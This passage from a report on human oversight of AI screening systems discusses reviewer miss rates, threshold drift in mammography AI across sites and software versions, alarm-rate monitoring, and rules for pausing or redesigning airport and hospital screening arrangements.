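Counting checks was not much better. Participants did at least one optional check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but a check of the likely problems produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those, the participant saw the evidence but did not recognise it. Similarly, many students in the life-support experiment opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

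Time was more informative than gaze, heart and breathing measurements, which gave no reliable sign of success. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, and the share of time without typing was 62% for fixed defects and 43% for the others. The time difference is hard to interpret, though, because anyone who found a defect then had to fix it, which may account for some of the extra minutes.

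Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results, so the study does not show that oversight weakens with repetition. A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

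For sensor review, the most useful result is that confident, visibly busy people can miss what matters. The programmers' times do not apply to airport screening, because programmers spent minutes on each task, could run their own tests, and met a defect in two thirds of the tasks, while a screener has seconds per bag and may never see a real bomb. Airport screeners also get faster during a session without necessarily becoming worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

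A sensor operator can still use review times to decide where to look more closely, by comparing them with the same reviewer's earlier times on similar items. Some records need no comparison. For example, a reviewer who approves a 30-second video clip after five seconds at normal speed has not watched the rest of it. If times are only shorter than usual, the operator should check how well the reviewer catches planted errors before concluding that the reviewer has become careless.

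### When sensors, targets or software change

An AI system's performance can get worse even if no one changes the system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run of Google's system at 12 London sites, in which its results did not affect patients. The researchers had set the alarm threshold using images from 2016, but the run took place in 2023. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

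*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another British programme, the supplier's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, not to the AI, then roughly tripled the recall rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. Such problems may be hard to predict from published accuracy figures, because most studies test an algorithm at one site on one device, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out.

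The alarm rate gives the quickest warning because nobody has to know which alarms were correct. If a machine normally flags 1,000 of 10,000 items a day, the count will usually fall between about 940 and 1,060 if only chance affects it. Real counts vary more than that, as they did from week to week at the London sites, so an operator should set the limits from several months of records. Misses are far too rare to track this way, since only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London run had a cancer that screening found.

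A machine can flag as many bags as before while missing a new kind of weapon, so a stable alarm rate does not prove that it still works. Two further checks help locate a fault. Running the same stored images through the machine every day reveals changes in the software. Scanning the same physical test object also reveals changes in the sensor, which stored images bypass. When a new kind of target appears, the operator needs examples of it for both the machine and the planted tests. Until those examples are available, the operator should treat the miss rate for that target as unknown.

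Because a supplier's update creates a new system, even under the same name, the contract should require notice of every update and let the operator keep the old version until testing is complete. The new version can first run on the same items as the old one, without showing its results to reviewers. The operator should examine the targets that only the old version found, because the new version can score better overall and still miss more targets of one type.

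An update may change the reviewer's work even if accuracy stays the same. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If an update moves some items from "doubtful" to "clear", reviewers no longer see them. The operator should repeat the combined arm of the test whenever an update changes which items reviewers see, how many alarms they get or how the marks look.

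### When to pause or redesign

The operator should set the limits for a pause before the system goes into use, when no queue of passengers or patients can influence the decision. Suppose the limit is a 20% miss rate on planted items, and reviewers miss 12 of 30 in a month. If the true rate were exactly 20%, 12 or more misses would occur in about one month in 100, so the operator should act without waiting for more data. At the same true rate, reviewers would reach a limit of eight misses by chance about one month in four, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

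| Finding | Immediate action | Before normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the software, threshold or sensor without a test | Return to the last tested version or settings | Test the change silently, then with reviewers if it affects their work |
| The alarm rate leaves its usual range without a known cause | Check the sensor and add a second review | Find the cause and recalibrate |
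| Reviewers miss too many planted targets | Add a second review or a physical search for that type | Repeat the planted test with new items |
| Reviewers no longer have the time they need | Slow the flow or bring in more staff | Measure misses at the new pace |
| A cancelled alarm still sets off a response | Disconnect that response | Rehearse a cancellation successfully |

Pausing does not always require switching the machine off. In the invented example, the combined system misses 16% of targets and unaided reviewers miss 30%, so switching the machine off would nearly double the misses. The reviewer-alone arm of the test shows how safe it is to fall back on unaided review, provided the operator has repeated that arm recently enough to reflect any skill reviewers have lost. If neither the faulty system nor unaided review is safe enough, the operator has to stop the flow of items.

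A pause can also be limited to the affected work. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's clinical lead suspends a brain-scan AI for the uses where it has failed, informs the digital health team and reports the problem to the supplier. An airport could similarly stop automatic clearance for laptops but keep it for other items.

If the same limit is exceeded again after a repair, the operator should change the arrangement instead of retraining the reviewers again. The three-arm test shows which change to make. If reviewers dismiss correct alarms, the operator should make a search compulsory. If they overlook unmarked targets they could have found, it should require them to give a first answer that they cannot withdraw without someone else's agreement. If reviewers and the AI miss the same targets when working separately, it should use another kind of sensor. Whoever approves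 the restart should not also be responsible for keeping the queue short.
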